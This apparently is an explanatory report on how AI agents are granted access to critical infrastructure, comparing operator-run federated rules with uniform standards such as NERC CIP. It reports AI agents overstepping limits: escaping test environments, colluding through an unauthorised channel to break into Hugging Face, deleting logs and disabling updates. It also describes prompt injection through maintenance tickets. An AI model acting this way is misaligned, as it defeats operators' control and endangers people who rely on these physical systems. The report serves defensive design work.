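# Federated and uniform security requirements for AI access to critical infrastructure

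## Who grants AI systems access to critical infrastructure, and on what terms

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and services that a society cannot go without for long, such as power grids, water systems, hospitals and communications networks. The United States divides it into 16 sectors, and thousands of separate operators run it. Each operator is responsible for securing its own infrastructure and now has to decide which AI systems may connect to it and under what controls.

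People disagree about who should write the rules for granting AI systems access to critical infrastructure. In the federated approach, each operator sets and enforces its own access rules, and a shared layer lets other organisations read those rules and the proofs of meeting them. In the uniform approach, one body sets requirements that bind every operator in its scope. In both cases, the rules have to reach the AI suppliers, which are the companies that provide the AI systems or the models they run on.

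Infrastructure differs from an ordinary office network because of its operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes such as pumps, breakers and turbines. A fault in OT can therefore open a valve, not just lose data or waste time. Engineers often place a plant's systems on a scale called the Purdue Model. Sensors and actuators sit at Level 0, local controllers at Level 1, the systems staff use to supervise a process or a whole site at Levels 2 and 3, and business networks at Levels 4 and 5. In December 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in other countries noted that machine learning used to predict equipment faults typically sits at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically sit at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

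AI in these organisations is old. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, traced the scanning of security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s. They found no explicit example of generative AI in OT in the reports they examined, though many of those reports were vague about what kind of AI they meant. Two years later vendors sell AI agents that write control logic. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, where a chatbot only answers questions. (US federal documents may now use another word for all of this. As ExecutiveGov reported, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" for the same technologies.)

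### Three kinds of access

The most limited kind of access is that of an assistant an operator runs for its own staff. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, uses one to help review planned maintenance. Owners of power plants and lines must ask before they take equipment out of service, and someone has to check every request. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described the project at its pilot stage as a tool that would read past requests and operating procedures, flag anomalies and suggest next steps, but leave the final decision to staff. The tool is now in daily use. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that it processes more than 500 requests a night in under eight minutes and that reviewers keep their authority. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies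 the tool, so the figures come from an interested party. The nuclear operator Southern Nuclear has had a comparable agent since June 2025, which helps crews prepare work packages and troubleshoot equipment, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*. For assistants like these, the main access questions are what the tool may read and where the data goes.

A vendor's maintenance agent raises harder questions, because the vendor built it, chose the model inside it and can update both. Products on sale are getting close to this. In November 2026 Siemens (2026) launched an agent for a control system used in chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants. It explains and checks existing control logic and builds new control modules. Siemens advertises that a related agent for its factory automation software executes engineering tasks end to end, and offers it to more than 600,000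 users. Engineers use these tools at their desks, whereas a maintenance agent would log in from outside and apply the same abilities to equipment in service.

Other organisations may also send agents, such as a neighbouring utility's scheduling agent or a customer's. The operator may know almost nothing about these agents. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) points out that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, secures the channel but verifies nothing about the agents using it. The receiving side cannot tell who built the other agent or which model it runs. Designers of grid software already plan to use such protocols. Khuhro describes a design from a US national laboratory in which agents that check the grid for overloads coordinate through them.

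An AI agent can also gain access to a system without anyone having decided to admit it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described how a user's AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the Australian gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The gym had presumably never considered whether to admit agents. The stakes were small, but in other incidents in 2026 agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside companies' systems. In POWER magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, a Siemens Energy executive urged infrastructure operators to treat those incidents as near-misses.

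For now, operators largely decide whether AI systems get access to critical infrastructure and on what terms. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that, as of August, no US state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. General security laws still apply where they exist.

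### What can be common and what can be local

An operator that admits an agent settles four separate matters, and arguments about "common rules" often run them together.

The requirement is what must be true before or during access, for instance that the agent's permission to change anything ends when the job ends. The control is the tool or procedure that makes it true. One operator might issue the agent a credential that expires after two hours, while another might have a technician turn a key switch on the controller and turn it back afterwards. The evidence, which security people call assurance, is whatever gives an outsider grounds to believe that the control exists and works, such as a log, an assessor's report or an attestation (a signed statement about the state of a system). Finally, someone must decide whether to admit the agent and be accountable for that decision.

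The operator wants proof about the agent, but may also have to provide proof about itself to a regulator or a neighbour on the same grid.

Each of the four can be common to all operators or local to one, which makes 16 combinations, not counting partial sharing. The table lists some of the combinations that people debate, from no sharing to a single mandated tool.

| Arrangement | Requirement | Control | Evidence | Decision to admit |
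|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Local | Local | Local | Local |
| Shared language | Local, in a common format | Local | Local, in a common format | Local |
| Shared assessments | Local | Local | Common: one test report serves everyone | Local |
| Common minimum | Common floor, local additions | Local | Either | Local |
| Binding standard | Common | Local, within limits | Common audit | Local, within the rules |
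| Central approval | Common | Local | Common | Common: one body keeps the list |
| One mandated tool | Common | Common | Common | Common |

The rows are not strictly ranked by how federated they are. Operators who share test reports but not requirements have more uniform evidence, but less uniform requirements, than operators who share minimum requirements and keep their test reports private. It is hard to say which group is more federated.

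Existing regimes also mix uniform and local requirements. The CIP standards, the mandatory security rules for the North American bulk power system, would usually be called uniform, but they now allow alternative local measures that meet the same security objective, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. A federated scheme, in turn, cannot be entirely local. It needs common formats and trust anchors, which are organisations whose signatures the others accept as the starting point for checking credentials. Without these, an AI supplier would still have to contact each operator separately.

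Hayum and colleagues list ten factors that shape the risk of an agent, including what it may change, how well the operator isolates it and whether its actions are reversible. They conclude that no configuration suits every deployment, which favours local choice, mainly over controls. Crichton and colleagues report large gaps in money, staff and expertise between operators, even within one sector. This favours giving the weaker operators ready-made help, mainly with writing requirements and checking evidence. A scheme could therefore share requirements and evidence checks across operators while letting each choose its own controls.

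### One maintenance agent and 40 operators

Suppose a vendor of industrial controllers offers the same maintenance agent to 40 electricity and water operators. The largest are power companies with round-the-clock control rooms and their own security teams. The smallest is a water utility where one employee looks after both the office computers and the pumps. The 40 operators run different generations of the vendor's controllers alongside other makers' equipment, and they have bought different firewalls, login systems and remote-access gateways. The agent runs in the vendor's cloud on a model that the vendor rents from an AI developer, so it has two AI suppliers.

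The agent has to read alarm histories, sensor trends, software versions, controller settings and maintenance tickets. Even this read access is sensitive. The December 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners identifies engineering data such as network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams as highly valuable to attackers. It also warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more precise damage. The vendor would hold such data for 40 operators in one place.

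The risk depends more on what the agent can change than on what it can read. Some agents only open and close maintenance tickets. Others may also install software updates on controllers, adjust alarm thresholds and, if the operator allows it, rewrite the logic that controls when a pump starts. Hayum and colleagues treat an agent that can only read as a fundamentally different risk from one that can modify systems, even when an attacker has compromised both in the same way.

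Even without an attacker, the agent might apply a logic change meant for one generation of controller to another and leave a pump running dry. It might also pursue its goal too literally. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that disables security updates because the reboots would reduce uptime. An attacker could plant text in a maintenance ticket that the agent treats as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. An attacker could also steal the vendor's credentials and gain the agent's permissions, possibly at all 40 sites.

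*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months in 2026, causing pressure loss and flooding. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. Cyberattacks with physical impact are still rare. Waterfall, a security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. A vendor's agent with write access would add another way to cause such physical harm.

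### What the joint government guidance asks of operators

Two documents come closest to stating common terms for such an agent. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the first, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work. The document's four principles are to understand AI, consider whether AI suits the OT task at all, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

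The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products. Operators should also ask where the model runs and whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. Vendors should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and operators should be able to turn AI features off. For data, the agencies prefer that the OT network send out what the AI needs, so that the AI never has standing access to the network. They want a human in the loop for active control, logs that record the AI under an identity distinct from any person or machine, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also concede that current international AI standards mostly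 fit IT environments.

Six agencies from five of those countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It deals mainly with agents built on large language models in IT environments, and refers readers to CISA's page on the earlier principles for OT. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from an agent that holds more access than its job needs. Whoever captures the agent, or a minor tool attached to it, inherits that access, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted identity did the work.
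- Design and configuration risks come from the set-up. If the system checks permissions only at start-up, an old "allow" can go on working after it should have lapsed.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or exploitable ways. In the agencies' scenario, somebody outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent deletes the logs, because its write access lets it.
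- Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and outside components, through which one fault can cascade.
- Accountability risks appear afterwards, when a chain of agents and scattered logs leaves nobody able to tell which step caused the error.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to start them with little access and widen it in stages, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity in a trusted registry, and systems should refuse any agent that the registry does not list. A policy decision point should check every request and decide whether to allow it, and a policy enforcement point then carries out the decision. A human must approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions are high-impact.

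None of this is binding. The December document includes the sentence "All actions taken under this document are voluntary", and the May document describes its content as general in nature. Of the four parts, the agencies have written only the requirements, which are common to all operators, and have left the controls, the evidence and the decision to each operator.

An operator that followed both documents closely would probably let the vendor's agent read exported data but refuse it standing write access to controllers. Beyond that, operators' answers would differ. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but let each organisation decide how to classify them. A power company could reasonably call a software update on a standby pump low-risk, while a small water utility could not say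 the same of an update on its only pump. The vendor would have to get each of the 40 answers separately, because the guidance provides no common format for them.

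## How a shared layer can signal requirements while operators keep their own tools

If each of the 40 operators published its access rules in a common format, at an address that software can find automatically, the vendor could read them all with one program. Each operator would keep using the security tools it already owns. The operators would share only a coordination layer, meaning the formats, registries and messages they use to signal requirements and exchange warnings.

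### Why operators would want to keep their own tools

A pump controller can stay in service for decades. Many controllers communicate over Modbus, a 1979 protocol that in its original form cannot check who sent a command. Old controllers also generally cannot run modern identity software. If a rule required all 40 operators to install the same agent-management product on every controller, some of them could not comply.

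They can, however, put a gateway in front of the old device. In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax recommends a gateway called a proxy for services that accept only a static key (a fixed password for programs). The proxy adds the key to the agent's request before passing it on, so the agent never sees the key and cannot leak it. Thakker was talking about business software, but a proxy should also work for a controller that has one shared password or none. The right gateway depends on the device behind it, and the 40 operators have many different devices.

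Replacing the tools operators already have would also cost them money. Staff would have to learn the new product, and engineers may have to stop the process while they change the equipment that guards it. A small water utility would probably pay for this out of the same budget as its pipes. The money already spent on existing tools is by itself a weak reason to keep them, since it doesn't make a poor firewall any better.

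Local knowledge of the process is probably the best argument for letting operators keep their own tools. The water utility's one technician knows how many hours the town's tank will last if the only pump stops, and whether the pump's controller can go back to its old software after a failed update. Someone writing national rules knows neither. The May 2026 guidance lets each organisation classify its own agents' actions, presumably for this reason.

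Operators can also change their own controls quickly, which matters more with AI than with most technology because AI use is changing so fast. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that writes identity standards, submitted its *Response to NIST Request for Information* to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026. The foundation wrote that most people a year earlier had used AI through chatbots without tools, whereas agents now run code, send email and make financial transactions. Security practice and regulation have both fallen behind. An operator that learns in the morning of a new way to trick maintenance agents can tighten its gateway that afternoon, while a body that sets binding rules for thousands of operators would normally have to consult them first.

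The same freedom lets an operator loosen a control because a contractor is waiting. The Foundation reports that identity teams get days rather than months to open company systems to agents, and that reusing old static keys is the easiest way to meet the deadline.

These reasons support local tools but don't justify a shared layer, since an operator could accept them all and still make the vendor telephone. The case for a shared layer depends on how many organisations are involved. The OpenID Foundation argues that many of the risks around agents come from how organisations decide whom to trust. They keep improvised lists of approved partners, register keys by hand and have weak means of withdrawing permission. Two companies can manage this way, but it breaks down when many organisations send agents to one another.

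No published proposal seems to make the whole case for critical infrastructure. The Foundation's response comes closest, because it recommends a shared framework for establishing trust on top of whatever enforcement each organisation runs. The Foundation wrote the standard it offers as an example, so it has an interest in the answer.

The design in the rest of this section therefore combines existing standards. OAuth 2.0, the basic protocol for granting one program access to another, is widely used. The method for discovering an operator's requirements became an internet standards document in April 2025, and some agents already rely on it. OpenID Federation, which lets parties with no prior relationship check one another's credentials, reached version 1.1 in May 2026. There seems to be no agreed vocabulary yet for a plant's requirements, such as who must approve a change to a controller.

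Security vendors are also building shared layers. Anthony (2026), in *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security*, reported that the identity company Okta has allied with AWS and CrowdStrike to combine identity signals and runtime controls across vendors. An operator that uses other companies' tools would presumably gain less from this alliance than from an open standard.

### One access request, step by step

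Suppose the vendor's agent has to install a software update on a controller at one of the power companies, which has put a gateway in front of the controller. The request uses OAuth 2.0, so the agent first gets an access token from an authorization server that the power company runs. The token is a kind of digital pass that carries permissions called scopes. The agent then presents the token to the gateway, which accepts it.

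The power company begins by publishing its requirements. *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (Jones, Hunt and Parecki, 2025), which engineers usually call RFC 9728, defines a record for this purpose. The record is a text file of named fields, and any program can find it by inserting a fixed path into the gateway's address. The only required field holds that address. Optional fields list the authorization servers that issue tokens for the gateway and the scopes on offer, and specify whether the agent must always bind its token to a key. A bound token works only with a private key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies the token alone cannot use it. Other fields link to pages for human readers, such as terms of service and rules on the use of data.

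The agent can find this record without advance set-up. It sends the gateway a request with no token, and the gateway rejects it and returns the record's address. The agent fetches the record and compares the gateway address in it with the one it just used. If they differ at all, the agent must discard the record, which makes it harder for an impostor to pose as the power company. If they match, the agent picks an authorization server from the record, fetches that server's description, obtains a token and repeats its original request. Jones and colleagues set out the exchange in 11 steps.

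The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, uses the same method, as AuthHero's *RFC 9728* explains. If the power company's gateway offered its functions as MCP tools, the vendor's agent could find the right authorization server by itself. AuthPlane's *Reading RFC 9728* notes that before that standard existed, a client had to know the server in advance. Support is still uneven. AuthHero, which makes login software, lists the feature as planned in its documentation, so for now somebody has to point agents at an AuthHero server by hand.

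Next the agent presents its credentials to the authorization server. Ideally these belong only to the agent. The OpenID Foundation calls this its most important recommendation, because when an agent logs in as a person, the logs don't show which of them acted. Thakker adds that an agent doing a job for the business acts under its own identity, while an agent doing a task for one person should carry both its own identity and that person's, with only the permissions they share. The vendor's agent would usually act under its own identity, but if one of the vendor's engineers had launched it for a particular repair, the power company's log should show the engineer too.

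The agent also has to specify the access it needs. A scope such as "maintenance" is too broad for a power plant. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that allows much more specific requests. The agent could then name the controller, the update and the hours when it needs access. SpruceID, a company that makes digital credentials, proposed to NIST that agents should carry their permissions as signed credentials, which each system they reach could inspect. That would help an operator read an agent's permissions, but the operator would still have to decide whether to honour them.

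The power company's policy decision point now checks the request against the company's rules. It needs to know who is asking, for what action, on which equipment and in what circumstances, and it returns a yes or a no. It should be ordinary software, not a language model, so that the same request always gets the same answer however persuasive the text around it is. NIST's post describes AuthZEN, a specification that standardises the messages other software exchanges with decision and enforcement points. An operator using AuthZEN could replace its decision software without replacing its gateway, or keep a decision point it wrote itself.

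If the answer is yes, the gateway acts as the policy enforcement point. It opens a connection to the one controller, passes the update through in whatever protocol the controller supports, closes the connection and writes a log entry. Thakker warns that if a proxy attaches credentials to any request the agent makes, a hijacked agent can use it to reach everything behind it, and that agents sharing one credential behind the proxy look identical in the logs. Because a proxy concentrates authority in one place, Thakker wants it to have a separate identity for each agent, the fewest possible permissions and a list of permitted destinations.

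The power company can change its rules at any time. Under RFC 9728, the gateway may answer any request with a fresh pointer to the record to signal that the contents may have changed, and the agent should then fetch the new version. An operator that tightened its rules could therefore alert the vendor's agent at the next request, without writing to anyone.

### How an operator checks a supplier it has never met

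Because anyone can sign a credential, the power company has to know that the signing key belongs to the vendor's issuer, the server that provides credentials for the vendor's agents.

Two organisations can establish trust by exchanging keys directly. With 40 operators and, say, 25 suppliers, that would take 40 × 25 = 1,000 exchanges, and more whenever somebody replaced a key. *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a third party to mediate trust instead. Each organisation then enrols once, for a total of 40 + 25 = 65 enrolments. The trust anchor is at the top, and all members accept its signature.

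The scheme uses signed documents called entity statements. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Federation* (2025), an entity statement contains the information a member needs to take part, and can also contain policies for other members under its authority. Every member publishes a statement about itself, and the organisation directly above it signs another statement about it that includes the member's public keys.

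Suppose the vendor belongs to an association of controller makers, and the association belongs to a federation whose trust anchor is a body for the electricity and water sectors. (Both organisations are invented.) The power company's server builds a chain from the vendor to the trust anchor as follows:

1. It fetches the statement that the vendor's issuer publishes about itself. This statement names the association as the organisation above it.
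2. It fetches the association's statement about itself and finds out where to send questions. It then requests the association's signed statement about the vendor.
3. The association's statement about itself names the sector body, so the server asks the sector body for its signed statement about the association.
4. The server already has the sector body's public key, because staff installed it when the power company joined. With that key it checks the statement about the association. The association's key, which it finds there, lets it check the statement about the vendor, and the vendor's key lets it check what the vendor published about itself. That includes the key that signed the agent's credential.

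If any signature fails verification, the server should refuse the credential. The OpenID Foundation insists on this and warns against systems that quietly fall back on old keys or manual settings instead.

Internetstiftelsen, the Swedish Internet Foundation, describes the benefit as being able to add new members without static configuration. A supplier that joined the association in the morning could present credentials to all 40 operators that afternoon without any operator changing a setting. But this also means that nobody at the power company has looked at the new supplier. An operator should therefore treat a valid chain as grounds only for considering the supplier's request.

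Organisations higher in the chain can also narrow what the members below them may declare. Let the sector body allow agents in its federation to request three permissions, which are to read alarm history, to read controller settings and to install updates. The association is more cautious and allows its members only alarm history and updates. The vendor declares that its agent may request alarm history, updates and changes to control logic. The power company's server keeps only what appears in all three lists:

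{history, settings, updates} ∩ {history, updates} ∩ {history, updates, logic} = {history, updates}

Logic changes are excluded because the organisations above the vendor did not allow them. The association could not have restored them, because each further list can only remove permissions. Existing identity federations use this kind of policy for technical matters, such as restricting which signature algorithms a member may use.

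The sector body has in effect set a uniform limit inside a federated scheme without choosing any operator's firewall. But it has power over every supplier in its federation, so it matters a great deal who runs it. Operators may have some choice about that. The OpenID Foundation expects large organisations to govern their own trust anchors and smaller ones to adopt somebody else's as a service. The power companies in the example could probably run their own, while the water utility would have to pick an existing one and rely on it.

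A chain shows that the vendor is a member and which keys belong to it, but it does not show the quality of the agent. OpenID Federation has trust marks for that purpose. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Federation* (2024), an earlier draft, defines a trust mark as a statement of conformance to a well-scoped set of requirements, as determined by an accreditation authority. An issuer grants the mark after checking that the member meets those requirements. A laboratory might, for instance, test the vendor's update procedure on two generations of controller and issue a mark for it, so that all 40 operators could use the same test.

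But the vendor's agent can change after the test. Its abilities can grow while its level of trust and its permissions stay the same, which the identity industry group Kantara Initiative calls "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The AI developer could also replace the model behind the agent without any change to the vendor's keys or membership. A useful trust mark would have to name the versions the laboratory tested and expire fairly soon.

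### Two operators, the same credentials

The vendor's agent now sends the same request to the power company and to the small water utility. It asks to read a month of alarm history and to install an update on a pump controller. At both it presents a credential that is valid for ten minutes and bound to a key, a complete chain to the sector body, and a trust mark for updates on the two newest generations of controller. The two operators have published these requirements:

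| Requirement | Power company | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Trust anchor | Sector body | Sector body |
| Longest life of a credential | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Credential bound to a key | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions on offer | Read history, install updates | Read history |
| Trust mark for updates | Must cover the controller's generation | None, as no agent may install updates |
| Human approval | Control-room engineer, for each update | None, as no agent may make changes |
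| Hours for changes | 01:00 to 04:00, standby pumps only | None |

At the power company, the agent asks at two in the morning to update the software on a standby pump's controller, which is a recent model. The decision point checks that the trust mark covers the controller and sends the request to the engineer on shift. The engineer approves it, and the gateway lets the update through. If the update fails, the main pump keeps running and the engineer restores the old software.

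The water utility also accepts the credentials as genuine but gives the agent less access. Its authorization server issues a token for alarm history only, which the agent reads from a copy on a server outside the plant network, with no connection from that server to the controller. The utility limits access because it has only one pump, its controller is two generations older than any the laboratory tested, and its technician is asleep at two in the morning. The technician will install the update by hand on a weekday, when the tank is full.

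Both decisions are reasonable, and the vendor learned the rules without a meeting. A single rule for both operators would have been too strict for the power company or too loose for the water utility, unless whoever wrote it had foreseen standby pumps, old controllers and technicians who were asleep.

The record is the weak spot, because RFC 9728 has fields for only two of the seven rows in the table, the permissions on offer and the binding of credentials to keys. Operators would have to put the other five in their own fields or on a linked page for human readers. RFC 9728 permits extra fields but requires software to ignore any that it does not understand. That rule is sensible on the web, where a new field should not break old programs, but in a plant it means that an agent unfamiliar with the "human approval" field will carry on as if it were not there. The operator's decision point therefore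 has to check for the approval and refuse the request when it is missing. The operators also have to agree on names for the extra fields if the vendor is to read all 40 records with one program.

A published record can also help an attacker. The power company's record shows which pumps agents may alter and when. RFC 9728 lets operators leave some permissions and authorization servers out of the record, and a careful operator would probably publish the minimum and show the rest only to suppliers that had identified themselves.

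Somebody has to write these records, and many of the rules probably exist today only in contracts. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a proof of concept by two competing telecoms companies, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, in which language models turn contractual obligations into network access policies. A Vodafone manager said that an agent could finish within a day what would typically take an engineer several weeks of coordination. Every policy goes through a dry run before it takes effect, and the rollout is gradual. A person must approve any high-risk change to identities, and testers deliberately feed the system conflicting or incomplete data. This approach could help a water utility with one technician, though the technician would still have to notice if the model had misread the contract.

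### NIST's tenets for agent identity

The most substantial public work on the identity part of this design is a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. It began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which NIST asked basic questions about how AI agents differ from other software agents, how an organisation might identify them, and what information an agent's identity must contain. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts work of this kind, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Respondents disagreed on whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, but more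 favoured extensions.

NIST made a similar argument in its August post. It found that people were sharing their own passwords with agents, giving them long-lived keys and granting them far more access than their tasks require, all habits that it noted security staff have fought for decades. Existing standards such as OAuth already allow short-lived and narrow credentials. NIST presents these standards as a starting point and says they will have to evolve.

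*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October and set out ten tenets. Harold Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and should be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, with humans involved when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. A tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter should record its actions.

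NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets. An example is the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Suppose an attacker writes in a maintenance ticket that the agent should also reset a pump's alarm limits. If the agent's credential shows who delegated the job, the decision point can determine that the attacker was not among them. Under least privilege, the agent probably has no permission to change alarm limits. The ticket also cannot alter the rules, which are kept outside the agent, or persuade the decision point, which applies them deterministically. Any one of these measures might fail. For instance, least privilege might not block the request if the same job really did require a change to alarm limits.

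NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Tracing an action to its origin is one difficulty. The OpenID Foundation explains that when a person's request passes through several agents, existing token formats do not represent the path cleanly, and the last system may be able to identify only the last agent. This would matter if the vendor's agent handed parts of a repair to other agents. NIST's August post mentions work on Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the original authorization along the chain and narrow it at each step. No standard specifies how often an agent should ask a human for approval, either.

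The project's scope also leaves a gap for infrastructure operators. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the original plan did not cover external agents from untrusted sources, though NIST might add them later. The plan suits an operator's own assistant, but not agents from customers or unfamiliar companies, which operators most need a way to check. NIST has since decided to look at consumer-facing uses too, where the receiving organisation has little or no control over the agent's identity.

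NIST does not yet have a finished design for operators to adopt. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as soliciting comments. NIST plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, and eventually a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. It has not announced a demonstration for OT, so an operator with old controllers would have to work out for itself how the examples apply to that equipment.

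### What signalling cannot do

Publishing a requirement does not enforce it, even through OpenID Federation. The OpenID Foundation says its standard neither addresses prompt injection nor replaces decision and enforcement points. The earlier calculation removed logic changes from the vendor's permissions. If the power company's gateway let one through anyway, the chain of signatures would not stop it.

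A hijacked agent can also misuse access that it legitimately has, and Thakker points out that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy prevents this. The vendor's agent could meet every requirement in the power company's record and still install the wrong update on a pump it has permission to change.

Some agents will never read the record. Biometric Update's article on Kantara describes how OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The evaluator METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked in isolation, had set up an unauthorised communication channel, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. They found working credentials, shared access information and exploited vulnerabilities to get into systems outside the test. Published access rules would not have stopped them, because they were not asking for access.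 A gateway that rejects stolen credentials helps in such a case, provided the network has no way around it.

Requirements that depend on people are especially easy to publish but hard to keep. The power company's record requires an engineer to approve each update. NIST's August post warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex, and compares this to attacks that send login prompts until a tired user accepts one. An engineer who approved 60 updates a night without reading them would still satisfy the published rule.

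The vendor cannot see any of this from outside. If the water utility had forgotten about an old modem that lets contractors reach the pump controller directly, its published record would still offer only read access, and the vendor's agent would still receive a token only for alarm history. But anyone who knew the modem's number could change the controller's settings.

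## How a mandated common standard works: the North American power grid

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the North American bulk power system are an example of the uniform approach. One binding rule requires operators to authenticate anyone who dials in to their control equipment, as far as the equipment allows, and an auditor may ask for proof.

Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, certifies one organisation to write mandatory reliability standards. It certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit. FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008. FERC (2026) now lists 14, numbered CIP-002 to CIP-015, on subjects from staff training to recovery plans. They generally apply to equipment operating at 100 kilovolts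 or more and exclude local distribution. They therefore do not cover the water utilities among the 40 operators, and may not cover the smallest electricity companies.

### Drafting, voting and approval

A new standard starts as a formal request. A drafting team writes the text, NERC posts it for comment, and the industry votes. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) gives each industry segment equal weight so that no two interests can dominate. In a hypothetical example in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 10 regional grid operators count for as much as 250 transmission owners. A standard passes if more than 75% of the ballot pool takes part and more than two thirds of the weighted vote is in favour. The ten segments include owners of lines and power plants, traders, large and small customers, and regulators. Equipment vendors and AI suppliers have no segment of their own,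 although anyone with a legitimate interest can comment.

Operators therefore vote on the rules that will bind them, and they do reject drafts. They recently voted down CIP-002-8 twice, a standard that changes how owners of transmission lines classify their control centres. According to NERC's *Standards Actions* (2024), it received 32.54% approval in its first ballot and 47.72% in its second, then passed with 83.05% in October 2024. A field test had found that many owners could not tell whether the existing definition of a control centre covered them. The version that passed contains an exception for local systems that mainly serve nearby customers.

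Voters who know the equipment probably make a standard more workable but also less strict. FERC can partly offset this leniency, because a standard becomes binding in the United States only after FERC approves it, and FERC can order NERC to write one on a given subject.

The process is slow. The timeline below is for CIP-003-11, a new version of the rule for the grid's less critical sites. The early dates come from NERC (2024) and *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2024), a briefing by IESO, Ontario's grid operator.

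| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | NERC's board orders a review of the risk at these sites |
| November 2022 | The board accepts the review team's report |
| March 2023 | NERC's standards committee accepts the request for a new version |
| October 2023 to October 2024 | NERC posts four drafts for comment, and the last wins 93.89% |
| December 2024 | The board adopts the standard and NERC files it with FERC |
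| September 2025 | FERC proposes to approve it |
| March 2026 | FERC approves it |
| July 2029 | Operators must comply |

The process takes six years and three months from the accepted request to enforcement. Writing and voting took 21 months, FERC took 15, and operators have 39 to prepare. The total is almost eight and a half years if counted from the board's first instruction. The board accepted the report in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reviewers are very unlikely to have had AI agents in mind.

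More than half of the six years is preparation time. NERC's *Implementation Plan Project 2023-04 Modifications to CIP-003* (2024) justifies this by the need to rewrite procedures, hire and train staff, rearrange networks and install new equipment. Lew Folkerth of ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, warns in *CIP low impact from the ground up* (2026) that three years could be a tight schedule for a medium or large operator, partly because equipment may arrive late.

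NERC has accepted that its process for writing standards is too slow. *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the board approved changes to every stage in February 2026 and that NERC expected to phase them in from May. NERC can already move faster under pressure. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (POWER, 2026) describes an order of 16 July 2026 that gave NERC until the end of the year to file standards for data centres and other large computing sites. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that those standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October. They deal with the effect of sudden swings in demand on the grid, a problem unrelated to AI access that NERC had been studying since 2024. It's unclear whether NERC could write a standard on agents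 that quickly without earlier study.

### High, medium and low impact

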